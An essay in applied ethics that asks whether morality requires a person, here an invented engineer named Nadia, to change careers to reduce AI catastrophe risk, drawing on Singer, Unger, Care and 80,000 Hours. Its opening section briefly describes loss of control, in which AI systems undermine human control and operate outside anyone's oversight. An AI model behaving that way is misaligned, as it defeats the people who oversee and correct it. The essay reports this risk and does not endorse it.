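# Does morality require changing careers to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe?

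## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Some researchers and organisations hold that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and that too few people work on preventing one. If they are right, a person with an ordinary career might do far more good by switching to this work. The moral question is whether someone can act wrongly by staying in a decent, harmless career when they could work on reducing the risk from AI. This question belongs to the ethics of career choice, a small branch of applied ethics, and draws on an older and much larger dispute about how much people owe to strangers.

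### AI catastrophe and the work against it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. One kind of malfunction is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. People in this debate also worry about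 other routes to disaster, including engineered pandemics and a small group seizing power with AI's help.

Work on AI risk includes more than computer science. *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists technical research on preventing dangerous behaviour in AI systems, policy work in and around government, and security against failures that could end in catastrophe. It also lists support roles, such as recruiting and training people for the field, running organisations, and writing or other media work. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that only around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which roughly means getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them under control if they don't.

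### Careers, jobs, employers and fields of study

People use "changing careers" to describe several different kinds of change. The philosopher Michael Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, defines a career as the sort of work a person does for economic reasons, and a job as the specific arrangement by which the person earns an income. His example is Lionel Messi, whose career was professional football and whose job, when Cholbi was writing, was to play for Barcelona. When Messi left Barcelona in 2021 to play for another club, he changed jobs but not careers.

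An employer is the organisation a person works for. A programmer can change jobs without changing employer, by moving from a company's advertising team to its security team, or change employer without changing career, by leaving a bank to do similar programming at a hospital. A field of study is the subject a person trains in, and one field can lead to many careers. A mathematics graduate might become a teacher or an actuary. A student who switches from chemistry to computer science has changed field before starting a career.

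The words "decent" and "harmless" also need defining. Cholbi counts certain careers, such as torturer or professional assassin, as wrong in themselves. He thinks a job can also be wrong when the career is respectable, as when an accountant keeps the Mafia's books. He admits that a precise criterion is hard to find, but his rough one covers work that involves killing or severely injuring people, cheating them, violating their rights or causing them significant harm. The question about AI risk concerns people whose work does none of these things. Someone whose present job makes an AI catastrophe more likely faces a different objection, that they are helping to cause harm, and that objection could give them a duty to quit even if their next job did nothing to reduce the risk.

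### Nadia's case

Nadia is an invented person. She is 35, a structural engineer, and she loves designing bridges. She could retrain for a year and then work on AI risk for 30% less pay, which would mean a new career, job and employer and probably a new field of study as well. Two further figures complete the case, and they are assumptions rather than estimates:

- Her work on AI risk would have a 1 in 100 million chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive.
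- The switch would cost her a quarter of what a whole life is worth to the person living it.

A year of study and a smaller salary could hardly add up to a quarter of a life, so most of that loss must come from giving up work on bridges.

A little over eight billion people are alive. Multiplying eight billion by one in 100 million gives 80, so the switch saves 80 lives in expectation, that is, as an average weighted by probability. Nadia's loss is a quarter of one life. If it makes sense to weigh lives against each other in this way, the benefit to others is about 320 times her loss, leaving aside people not yet born and whatever good her bridges do.

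The figure of 80 is an average, though, not a count of identifiable people who will survive because Nadia changed careers. In one of 100 million equally likely cases, her work prevents the catastrophe and saves everybody. In all the others, it makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. It is not obvious that morality treats this gamble in the same way as saving 80 people drowning in front of her.

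### Beneficence, the supererogatory and the demandingness objection

Beneficence is the part of morality that concerns helping others, as distinct from not harming them. (Benevolence is a character trait, the disposition to help.) Nadia harms nobody by designing bridges, so if she has a duty to switch careers, it is a duty of beneficence.

Some philosophers deny that there are general duties of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* names Bernard Gert as the clearest dissenter. For Gert, moral rules forbid causing harm, while helping is an ideal that binds only people with a special role, such as a doctor's role towards patients. On his view, Nadia may stay in her current career. Murphy's *Help and beneficence* (2020) describes a similar minimal position, on which we must help only those with whom we have some special relation,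 and notes that it has trouble with emergencies. It seems false that you may walk past a stranger whose life you could save with little sacrifice.

Most moral philosophers accept at least that much, and the encyclopedia sets out one influential way of stating it. A person has a duty to help when someone else risks serious loss of a basic interest, the help is necessary and likely to prevent the loss, it brings no significant risk, cost or burden to the helper, and the benefit outweighs whatever burden remains. Nadia's case meets the first and last conditions, because everyone's life is at stake and the expected benefit is far larger than the burden. Her own contribution is very unlikely to prevent the loss, but under this formula she can count what she does jointly with others, so she might meet that condition if the field as a whole were likely to succeed. She fails the requirement that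 helping bring no significant burden, because a quarter of a life is significant on any reading.

So the duty of easy rescue does not apply to her. She could still have a duty to change careers, because the formula gives conditions under which a duty exists and does not rule out duties in other cases. Peter Singer, for example, has defended a much more demanding principle.

Even if Nadia has no duty to switch careers, switching might still be a good thing to do. Philosophers call acts that are good but not required supererogatory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the modern discussion began in 1958 with J. O. Urmson's article "Saints and Heroes". Moral philosophers had usually sorted acts into the obligatory, the forbidden and the merely permitted. Urmson pointed out that when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save others, his act fits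 none of these categories. He had no duty to do it, and "permitted" is far too weak a word for what he did. Philosophers still argue over whether an act must involve some sacrifice to count as supererogatory, since small favours seem to go beyond duty while requiring almost none. That dispute doesn't affect Nadia's case, because we are assuming that switching would be a large sacrifice for her.

The demandingness objection is the claim that a moral view is mistaken because it demands too much of people. In *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, Tanyi splits it into two claims, that the theory under attack makes excessive demands and that an adequate morality cannot do so. The objection is usually raised against consequentialism, the family of views on which the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. One of Tanyi's examples is an envelope on your desk, addressed to a charity that saves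 famine victims. Every pound would do more good in the envelope than anywhere else you could spend it, so a theory that requires you always to do the most good requires you to put in everything you have.

Sobel's *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* illustrates the intuition with Harriet Tubman, who made between 13 and 19 journeys into Maryland to free between 70 and 300 enslaved people, risking her life each time. She could probably have made one more. A theory that counts any act short of the best as wrong would imply that she was wrong not to, and Sobel thinks that criticism is plainly outrageous. He says the thought behind the objection is that morality will not dictate the most central and pervasive aspects of our lives, and a career is surely one of them.

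A judgment about Tubman may not apply to Nadia, because Tubman had already given nearly everything, whereas Nadia, as described, has given nothing. One can find the criticism of Tubman absurd and still think that an engineer with a comfortable salary could do more. Sobel doubts that the objection succeeds. He argues that its defenders have to explain why a burden that morality requires Nadia to bear should count for more than the burden that falls on other people if she does nothing.

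### Doing the most good, having most reason, and having a duty

Three claims about Nadia tend to run together:

- Switching would do the most good.
- Switching is what she has most moral reason to do.
- Not switching would be wrong.

The claim that changing careers would do the most good is only about outcomes. It is true on the assumed numbers, at least if her only alternative is to stay in her current career.

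The option with the best outcome may not be the one a person has most moral reason to choose, because outcomes may not be all that matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives a simple example. Killing one innocent person to save two strangers would leave more people alive, but it would presumably be wrong, because the innocent person's right to life outweighs the better result. Career choices seldom involve anything so stark, but they do involve promises and dependants. If Nadia had promised to see a half-built bridge through, or if her father relied on her salary for his care, she would have moral reasons to stay that do not reduce to counting lives. The case as described includes no such promise or dependant, so the option with the best outcome is probably also the one she has most moral reason to choose, though the two could differ for the many real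 engineers who have such commitments.

The contested step is from having most moral reason to do something to having a duty to do it. Suppose you can save a child from a burning building only by suffering severe burns. Going in is morally better than standing by, but few people would say that standing by is wrong. The encyclopedia gives an argument that this permission does not come from a tie between the reasons on each side. Suppose the child is holding a small dog, which you would also save by going in. If the reasons had been exactly balanced before, the dog would now make going in a duty, but it still seems that you may stay out. An act can therefore have more moral reason behind it than its alternative without being a duty.

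The argument about the dog rests on a judgement about a case, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks the bystander acted wrongly from the start. Maximising utilitarians think this because they hold that we must always bring about the best outcome. Their view merges the three claims into one and, as *The Demandingness Objection*, a page from an online introduction to utilitarianism, acknowledges, leaves no act supererogatory. Sobel mentions a scalar version of consequentialism, which ranks acts as better or worse but denies that there is any line below which they become wrong. A scalar consequentialist can tell Nadia that staying with her bridges is much worse than switching, but would say there is no further fact about whether staying is wrong.

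These claims are separate, so an objection to one may not affect the others. Brian McElwee argues in *Demandingness objections in ethics* that complaints about demandingness apply mainly to a theory's account of what morality requires, not to its ranking of actions. Someone can therefore defend Nadia's right to stay and still agree that switching would be better. Cholbi takes a similar position. He describes a biochemist, Gina, who must choose between laboratory research she would enjoy and a lobbying job that would probably save more lives. He says that taking the lobbying job would be admirable, but doubts that she is obligated to take it. He rejects what he calls the "maximalist view", that we must choose the permissible job or career that does the most good.

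The word "ought" obscures the difference because it has a strict use and a milder one. In the strict use, you ought to do what it would be wrong not to do. In the milder use, you ought to do the best of your permissible options. For example, perhaps you ought to send your mother flowers on her birthday, although morality requires only a card. Someone who tells Nadia that she ought to work on AI risk may mean that this is the best of her permissible options, or that she wrongs people by continuing to work on bridges.

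## The view that switching is recommended but not required

80,000 Hours tells its readers that work on AI risk is among the best things they could do with their careers, without saying that they have a duty to do it. The organisation has narrowed its advice as it has grown more alarmed about AI, but it makes only modest claims about people's moral obligations.

### From general career advice to AI

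In its general career guide, *Find a fulfilling career that does good*, 80,000 Hours told readers that they could make a major difference without changing jobs or making a major sacrifice. For instance, they could give 10% of their income to the world's poorest people or promote important causes.

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it reorganised its work around AI only in 2025, when it announced the change in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. 80,000 Hours thought that AGI might arrive soon, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence events before laws and norms settled. It would keep its older material on other causes but add little new material on them. It called this "taking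 a bet" that might not pay off, and said it still did not think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI.

The announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030. After January 2026 the organisation changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gives neither period a probability above 50%.

In July 2026 the organisation went further and stopped listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board. The board's manager explained the decision in 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*. After the AI progress of the preceding months, the manager thought it quite likely that transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would exist by 2040, and plausible that it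 would arrive within five years. The manager called this "an all-hands-on-deck situation" because there was so little time, things seemed unlikely to go well by default, and the work that might help remained very neglected. The manager thought AI progress was very unlikely to level off, but said jobs in other areas would matter relatively more if it did.

Junior posts in the three areas stayed on the board, mainly because people can use them to build skills for later work on AI. Posts in biosecurity and nuclear security also stayed.

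The manager answered several objections. One is that work outside AI is more tractable, meaning that extra effort makes more progress. The manager granted this but judged that the urgency and importance of AI outweigh it, without estimating either. Another objection is that some people are better suited to other work. The manager replied that fit usually depends on the type of role rather than the cause, since every cause needs people in operations, strategy and communications. This is a fair answer for an operations manager at a malaria charity, but a weaker one for Nadia, who is attached to bridges in particular and would not work on them at an AI policy institute.

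A third worry was that the board would lose its audience. According to 80,000 Hours, about 88% of the board's users since the 2025 shift had clicked only or mostly on posts relevant to transformative AI, 4% on a balance of the two, and 8% only or mostly on other posts. The change would therefore probably inconvenience few existing users. The figures are weak evidence of what altruistic people in general want, because the organisation had already been promoting AI work to its site's visitors.

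The manager also wrote that "we could be wrong", accepted that on some reasonable views the other jobs could do just as much good, and linked to three job boards that still list them. 80,000 Hours still named global health, factory farming and climate change among the "core problems" on its website in September 2026. The organisation no longer advertises jobs such as running a vaccination programme, but its reasons don't imply that a doctor who runs one acts wrongly by staying in her job.

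### What Benjamin Todd asks of his readers

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published a book of the same name in May 2026. According to Publishers Weekly, it updates a career guide he self-published in 2016.

In *Your most important decision*, an essay on why he wrote the book, Todd says that people can often find work with 10 or 100 times the impact of what they would otherwise have done, and sometimes 1,000 times. He estimates that at most a few thousand people work on the gravest risks from AI, which makes these risks over 100 times more neglected than global health. He also thinks that the factors behind a career's impact multiply, so a problem twice as pressing, a contribution twice as large and a chance of success twice as high together give eight times the impact.

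Todd advises people to list options that would be good for the world and fulfilling, then choose the one they would be best at. But if one problem is 100 times more pressing than another, working on it still has a fiftyfold advantage for someone half as good at the work. Fit here means how well Nadia would do the job. Todd treats how much she would miss her old one as a separate question.

Todd says little about duty. In EconTalk's *Making your 80000 hours count* (2026), the economist Russ Roberts asked him why a person shouldn't just earn as much as possible and be happy. Todd answered that many people care about making a difference, and that his advice is for them. To persuade someone who didn't care, he would point out how many lives a career can save and how dull many prestigious jobs are. He said he thinks of his life as having different spheres and tries to do what is best within each.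 Making the world better is one of them, and he was "definitely not saying that's the only thing people should focus on".

His main argument about sacrifice is that switching involves less of it than people expect. In *We reviewed over 60 studies about what makes for a dream job*, the first chapter of the book, Todd (2026) names five ingredients of a satisfying job: engaging tasks, helping others, being good at the work, supportive colleagues, and no serious drawbacks, such as a very long commute. Pay matters only a little. In one large American survey, life satisfaction rose from about 6.5 to 7 out of 10 as household income doubled from $40,000 to $80,000, and rose another half point with the next doubling. By that pattern, Nadia's 30% pay cut would correspond to a loss of about a quarter of a point, although Todd points out that the survey shows a correlation and may overstate the effect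 of money.

He also reports that people predict badly what will make them happy, that their interests change, and that a match between interests and job correlates only weakly with satisfaction. This should make Nadia less sure that she would dislike AI work, but it gives her less reason to doubt what she would lose by giving up bridge design, which she has done for years and knows she loves. Research on average workers cannot show that she would not suffer the assumed loss of a quarter of a life.

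Todd writes that people who do not switch can take a job that pays the bills and help through donations or volunteering, and that anyone who needs to look after themselves or their immediate family should do that first. A reader who commented on *Your most important decision* thought this caveat was too weak and wanted Todd to say openly that career choice is the most important decision mainly for middle-class people without dependants or other compelling obligations. Todd does refer to "the privilege" of being able to switch paths, but the title has no such qualification.

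### Opportunity or obligation

80,000 Hours' *What is social impact?* contains the fullest statement on duty. The organisation tentatively defines social impact as promoting total expected wellbeing, considered impartially and over the long term. It advises people to pursue impact while respecting other people's rights and their own important values, including family and personal projects. It says it makes no strong claims about what is morally obligatory, and mainly believes that helping more people is better than helping fewer. It tentatively suggests only one duty, which is to help other people when they would gain a great deal and we would lose little.

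80,000 Hours can rank harmless careers from best to worst without claiming that it is wrong to choose a lower-ranked one. It considers some careers unacceptable, and advises against harmful jobs even when they would allow someone to do more good. Readers may still feel some pressure, because the organisation also concludes that, if people have a lot of power to help others, social impact should be one of the main focuses of their lives.

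80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their resources and then do it. According to *Acting on Utilitarianism*, effective altruism, unlike utilitarianism, does not require people to sacrifice their own interests whenever others would gain more. Its members disagree about how far helping others is a duty. Peter Singer, one of the philosophers who inspired the movement, considers giving a moral duty for people who are comfortably off, while others call it an opportunity.

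In *Comparing the Impact of Donating a Portion of Income*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists, the original poster asked whether people are obliged to pursue high-paying careers in order to give more away, and whether someone who takes a lower-paid job they enjoy and gives 10% still meets the movement's expectations. A respondent answered that nobody has to maximise their income for charity at great personal sacrifice. The respondent admitted feeling the sense of obligation that had drawn them into the movement, but proposed "excitement as a healthier more sustainable frame".

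The respondent made two claims here. The first is psychological: people stay healthier and help for longer when they feel excited. This could be true even if they have a duty to help, just as parents may care for their children better when they aren't thinking about their obligations. The second claim, that there is no duty to maximise, needs a moral argument, and it leaves open whether people have a duty to do something less than the maximum.

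### Whether moral concern changes careers

The psychological claim raises the empirical question of whether people who feel more obliged to others choose different work. *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence Predicts Interest in High-Impact, Long-Term Oriented Careers* (Law, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) studied people who think future lives matter as much as present ones.

For their first study, Law and colleagues recruited 1,133 undergraduates at four American universities and analysed the answers of the 970 who passed an attention check. Of these, 200 expressed strong concern for people living 1,000 years from now and at least as much for people living later. On a scale from 0 to 100, this group was more interested than the other students in working on global health (51.9 against 37.2) and climate change (39.1 against 29.8). Its members also more strongly wanted a career in line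 with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly when deciding what to do now (75.8 against 59.1). But both groups had similarly low interest in AI safety and policy (27.6 against 26.6). Law and colleagues suggest that people associate the field with doom, but they did not test this.

In the second study, the researchers analysed 750 of the original 916 working adults. Those with strong, equal concern for future people rated their own jobs as better aligned with longtermism than the others did (51.3 against 40.5). Ratings by a separate group of 450 people who read the job descriptions showed no such difference (36.9 against 37.8), and neither did ratings by the AI model GPT-4o. People who care about the future may see something in their work that a short description leaves out, or they may be rating their own jobs too generously.

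Only the third study was an experiment. Law and colleagues randomly assigned 816 adults to a thought experiment or to no exercise. In the thought experiment, adapted from a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, people considered preventing harm to someone in the future and whether it matters when that person lives. All participants could then choose any of three free resources from 80,000 Hours: a career guide, a one-to-one advice session, and a book on existential risk. They then rated how much moral obligation they felt to protect future people, where 100 meant as much as to people alive today. The exercise raised the average rating from 41.1 to 55.5, but it had no detectable effect on how many resources people chose.

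People who felt more obligation chose slightly more resources, whichever group they were in. An obligation rating 50 points higher went with choosing about 16% more resources. Law and colleagues think this suggests that long-standing concern matters more than a brief prompt. However, they measured concern after people chose, so the choice could have influenced the rating.

The result fits the suspicion that making people feel more obliged is a poor way to get them to switch careers. It is far from settling the matter, because doing a single exercise and ticking a box for a free book is very different from reflecting for years and leaving a profession. No such result could show whether the duty exists, since people often fail to do what they accept they should.

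### A fixed share of concern

If careers differ a thousandfold in the good they do, giving impact even a small weight in choosing a career seems to let it override everything else. One answer to this problem, which fits Todd's idea of separate spheres, is modeled on the tithe, the custom of giving away a tenth of one's income.

Suppose a person gives 45% of the weight to family, 45% to their own happiness and 10% to doing good for the wider world. They are choosing between an office job and a high-impact job that would be bad for their family and make them unhappy. The result depends on how they score the good each job does:

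| Option | Family (45%) | Happiness (45%) | Doing good (10%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office job | 9 | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| High-impact job, good rated out of 10 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3.15 |
| High-impact job, good scored by amount | 3 | 2 | 1,000 | about 102 |

If the person rates every consideration out of ten, the office job comes out well ahead. If they instead use the actual amount of good each job does, the high-impact job comes out far ahead because it does a thousand times as much good, even though doing good has only a tenth of the weight. The argument for using ratings is that we already think this way about money. Someone who has pledged 10% of their income and then discovers a charity 1,000 times better than their old one should switch charities, but their pledge is still 10%.

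In the model's example, moving from the office job to the high-impact one gains 0.8 points for doing good, which outweighs a fall in happiness of up to about 1.8 points out of ten, provided the person's family is no worse off. People who would lose less than that should switch, even by their own modest weights. Nadia, who would lose a quarter of what a life is worth, probably should not switch.

But the weighted model has two weaknesses. First, it assumes the 10% figure. It shows how someone who gives strangers a tenth of their concern could choose consistently, but it doesn't explain why a tenth is enough, which a critic who thinks strangers are owed more will question. Second, careers are harder to divide than salaries. A person who tithes lets impact alone decide where that tenth of their money goes. The closest equivalent for a career would be to give a tenth of one's working hours to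 the best cause available. For Nadia, that would be 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work, after which she could return to working on bridges. A real tithe might therefore require more of her than the weighted model does, if four years were long enough to be useful and she could re-enter her profession afterwards.

### Saying that the world is at stake and that helping is optional

The claims that everyone may die and that helping to prevent it is optional are consistent, though they can sound absurd together. Whether everyone dies depends on what everyone does, and Nadia's own work has only a 1 in 100 million chance of making the difference. That chance is small enough to explain why her choice does not feel like one about the fate of the world. But it cannot by itself make helping optional, because the expected benefit to others is still about 320 times her loss.

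A manager at 80,000 Hours used the phrase "all hands on deck" to explain how the organisation would use its own job board. An organisation can devote itself to one problem without implying that every engineer must do the same. The phrase suggests something stricter than advice because on a ship it is an order, and the crew have agreed to obey orders. 80,000 Hours has no such authority over its readers, who have made no such agreement. Emergencies can create duties for bystanders too, but establishing such a duty takes a moral argument beyond the phrase itself.

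A stronger challenge to this view comes from a principle that 80,000 Hours itself tentatively offers, that we ought to help others when we can do them a lot of good at little sacrifice to ourselves. Consider a management consultant who finds her work boring, has savings and no dependants, and would be good at AI policy. Todd argues that people like her can often find work that does far more good and is also more rewarding. If he is right about her, switching would involve little or no sacrifice, so by the organisation's own principle she ought to switch. The stronger Todd's case that useful work makes people happier, the harder it is to maintain that switching is optional for people like her.

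80,000 Hours could reply that it offers the principle only as a possibility, and that people who switch risk retraining and then failing to find a job. That risk is real, but for some people it will be small. The view that switching is recommended but not required is therefore much easier to defend for Nadia, whose loss would be large, than for everyone who reads the advice.

Someone who thinks that Nadia may stay in engineering can also hold that she has a duty to help others on a serious scale, and that morality lets her choose how. Todd says that anyone able to earn a graduate salary in a rich country can save at least 80 lives over a career without changing jobs. Nadia's switch would also save 80 lives in expectation, but the figures match only because of the numbers assumed for her case. Giving to good charities would not make switching pointless, since she could do both, but it would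 let her do a great deal for other people while staying in engineering.

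## The view that switching can be morally required

Some philosophers would say that Nadia acts wrongly if she keeps designing bridges, even if she gives generously from her salary. They wrote mostly about famine and poverty rather than AI, and their reasoning goes back to an article by Peter Singer. To apply to Nadia, that reasoning must cover giving up a career as well as giving money, and a tiny chance of preventing a disaster as well as nearly certain rescues.

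### Singer's argument

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made destitute refugees of at least nine million people. His argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we morally ought to do it.
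3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

It follows that they ought to give. Singer uses "ought" in its strict sense, so he thinks that it is wrong not to give.

Singer supports the second premise with a famous example. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you will muddy your clothes. He adds that it makes no moral difference how far away the child is, or how many other people could help (defenders of the fair-share view dispute the second point). A sacrifice is comparable if it involves causing something equally bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote an equally important good.

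This is the strong version of the principle. It seems to require people to keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. Singer thinks the strong version is correct, but he also offers a moderate one, on which we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He argues that even the moderate version would rule out buying new clothes just to look well dressed while other people starve.

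Whether Nadia must switch depends on which version is right. Work that she loves and has done for years is morally significant by almost anyone's standards, so the moderate version lets her keep it. Under the strong version she has to compare what she would lose with what others would gain, and a quarter of a life is not comparable to 80 lives, so she must switch. The bored management consultant would give up little of significance by moving to AI policy, so even the moderate version may require her to switch.

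In a later postscript, Singer conceded that the moderate version is too weak, because people can escape it by sincerely regarding even fashionable clothes as morally significant. But the pond example doesn't show that the strong version is right, because the rescuer loses only clean clothes and so both versions require the rescue. Showing that Nadia must switch requires other cases, in which the rescuer has to give up something that matters.

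### From giving money to giving a working life

Singer accepted that, as the world is, we ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering", short of wearing ourselves out and becoming less effective. Critics of utilitarianism had objected to a similar implication, that everyone should work full time to increase happiness. Singer thought his conclusion counted against our ordinary standards, not against his argument.

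Extending the argument from money to work requires further assumptions, because people's labour is not interchangeable in the way their money is. Nadia has to be capable of useful work on AI risk, and that work has to do more good than she could do by staying in engineering and giving away part of her larger salary. If it wouldn't, Singer's principle would imply that she should stay and give.

Someone who gives away a tenth of her income keeps her occupation, her colleagues and the skills she is proud of, while someone who changes careers may lose them. Singer's principle allows for such losses, since a large enough sacrifice releases us from the duty, but it includes no scale for comparing a way of life with other people's survival. Singer thinks the strong version holds whether we use a utilitarian scale or each reader's sincere judgement. On the assumed numbers, the gap between Nadia's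 loss and what is at stake for others is so wide that most scales would give the same answer, unless they give her own interests extra weight. Singer rejects such extra weight because he thinks moral judgements must be impartial. He grants that people may do better overall if each mainly looks after their own life, but he regards this as a rule of thumb that gives way when others are starving.

### Norman Care on service and self-realisation

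The philosopher Norman Care applied this sort of thinking to careers in "Career Choice", a 1984 article in the journal *Ethics*. He asked whether people choosing a career should put service to others ahead of self-realisation, roughly the development of their own abilities and aims. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, lists the article among the few works that argue that it is impermissible to choose a non-altruistic career.

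Care thought that careers matter to the people who have them. Cholbi quotes his remark that "one may be, in important part, one's career". Cholbi concludes from this that people should be largely free to choose their careers, but Care thought that service should still come first.

*Moral Rules, Moral Ideals, and Use-Inspired Research* (Kovac, 2007) explains the view as Care developed it in later books. It applies to "competent" people, who can both realise themselves and contribute to others' lives. Care held that they must put service first in major decisions because much of the world's population is severely deprived, the gap between rich and poor countries is vast, and existing efforts to help are inadequate. He called this position shared-fate individualism.

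The duty Care defended, to put service first, depends on institutions failing. If everyone could pursue projects of their own, people could reasonably concentrate on theirs. If some people could not, but institutions relieved their deprivation effectively, a mixture of service and self-realisation would be acceptable. For Nadia, the corresponding question is whether governments and AI companies are managing the risk adequately. The small size of the field is some evidence that they are not, although a small field could be enough if the problem turned out to be easy.

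Care was mainly concerned with people who were already destitute, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. He did include future generations in the moral community, but his example was nuclear waste, which already exists and will stay dangerous for thousands of years. His argument needs a further premise to cover a danger that many experts think is unlikely or impossible.

Kovac, a chemist, shares Care's view of the world but asks less of scientists. He treats service as an ideal to aim at rather than an obligation, partly because scientists who neglect their own careers may lose the funding they need to do anything useful, and partly because their training limits the problems they can work on. He adds that research with no humanitarian purpose sometimes helps poor people anyway. These points explain why an attempt to serve others might fail or be unnecessary, but they would not excuse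 a scientist who could serve effectively and preferred not to. Nadia is in that position, because the case assumes that a year's retraining would make her useful.

### Peter Unger on changing jobs

In *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger (1996) makes more specific demands. He writes that it is seriously wrong for many academic lawyers not to move to a corporate firm and give away as much of the higher pay as they can. Philosophers who are not yet well established should, in his view, look for work in fields with more money. An established philosopher who is too old to retrain might be allowed to stay, but only if he changes the focus of his work so much that he would soon get little intellectual satisfaction from it. He might have to give up metaphysics, for example, and write socially useful applied ethics.

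Unger's main concern is money for children in poor countries, so he might say Nadia should take the best-paid engineering job she could find. His reasoning supports work on AI risk only if that would prevent more loss than donating. But he plainly thinks enjoying your job doesn't entitle you to keep it.

To show how much people may have to give up to live a morally decent life, Unger imagines a man called Bob who ends up with one leg and in a bad financial state so that two trapped children can live. Unger says even Bob is better off than millions of people, such as those who went blind in childhood for lack of vitamin A. On his view, anyone better off than Bob is at least modestly well off and can be required to give more. The lawyer would still be far better off than Bob after changing jobs, and so would Nadia on 70% of an engineer's salary.

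Unger also tries to show that morality can require someone to give up their life. In his first case, a trolley is rolling towards 30 trapped children, and you can divert it towards six other children or towards yourself. He thinks it is wrong to let the 30 die and wrong to kill the six, so you must divert it towards yourself. He sees no reason for a different answer if the trolley is instead heading for the six and you can only divert it towards yourself. He uses a similar case with more branches to argue that you must give up your life even to save two children. If that is right, it is hard to see how Nadia could be allowed to refuse to give a quarter of her life to save 80 people.

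This argument will not persuade someone who thinks that nobody has to die for strangers, because they will say from the start that you may let the 30 die. Unger admits that his answer is not self-evident, and says that people who share his outlook are more confident that we must make a significant contribution than that we must make one requiring enormous sacrifice. This matters for Nadia, whose contribution would require sacrifice.

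In the last chapter of his book, Unger argues that words such as "wrong" are flexible enough for a severe verdict in a philosophy book and a lenient one in everyday life both to be correct. Feldman (1998), in *Review of Peter Unger, Living High and Letting Die*, objects that this undermines the verdicts in the rest of the book, because it makes it correct to say, in ordinary conversation, that we have no obligations to distant children. Unger insists that his severe judgements fit morality better in all the most important senses. But if he is right about the language, a friend who tells Nadia over dinner that she is doing nothing wrong may be right too.

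### The argument applied to Nadia

With the missing steps filled in, the argument that Nadia must switch runs as follows:

1. The death of everyone alive would be extremely bad.
2. By switching, Nadia would reduce the chance of this by 1 in 100 million, and nothing else she could do would achieve as much.
3. Reducing the chance of a harm counts as preventing harm, in proportion to the reduction. Hers counts as saving 80 lives.
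4. A quarter of one life is not comparable in moral importance to 80 lives.
5. It is wrong not to prevent something bad when you can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

What Nadia's work would achieve and how much she would lose are empirical questions, and in real life nobody would know either answer precisely. The argument still holds if the estimates contain fairly large errors. Her chance of averting the catastrophe could be 320 times smaller, or about 1 in 32 billion, before the expected benefit to others fell to the level of her own loss. The argument would fail, however, if her work turned out to be as likely to increase the risk as to reduce it. It does not depend on lives in the far future, which would make the stakes far larger.

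The argument depends on Singer's strong principle and on treating a small chance of saving everyone as equivalent to saving 80 people. Unger says that it would be abominable to walk past the pond because you had only a 50% chance of saving the child, and that a costly rescue with a 25% chance of full success would still be a duty. Most people would agree about the pond. But he makes these claims about probabilities "within the relevant range", and 1 in 100 million is far below the probabilities in his examples.

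Engineers already add up small risks in their work. A crash barrier may lower each driver's risk of death only slightly, but it is worth building because it will almost certainly save lives across many drivers. Unlike the barrier, though, Nadia's work on AI would almost certainly save nobody.

Philosophers also disagree about how to weigh Nadia's loss against other people's gains. Her switching would give each person alive a 1 in 100 million better chance of surviving, while she would lose a quarter of her life. If we compare her with other people one at a time, her loss is 25 million times larger than anyone else's expected gain, so she may stay. If we instead consider only the outcome in which her work makes the difference, billions of people would each lose far more if she stayed than she would lose by switching. Adding up everyone's expected gains gives a total of 80 lives. Singer's pond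 example doesn't settle which comparison is right, because it contains one child whom the passer-by can certainly save.

### Whether the argument asks too much

A more general reply is the demandingness objection, but it relies heavily on an intuition that fewer people may share than philosophers suppose. In two experiments reported in 2014, Martin Bruder and Attila Tanyi found that people on average considered more extreme demands less reasonable. But even when the demands were highest, too few people disagreed with consequentialism for the intuition to count as widely shared.

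Singer anticipated the complaint that hardly anyone will live up to his conclusion. He thought that few of us will do everything we ought to do, because most people are somewhat self-interested, but that it would be dishonest to treat this as evidence that we have no duty to do it.

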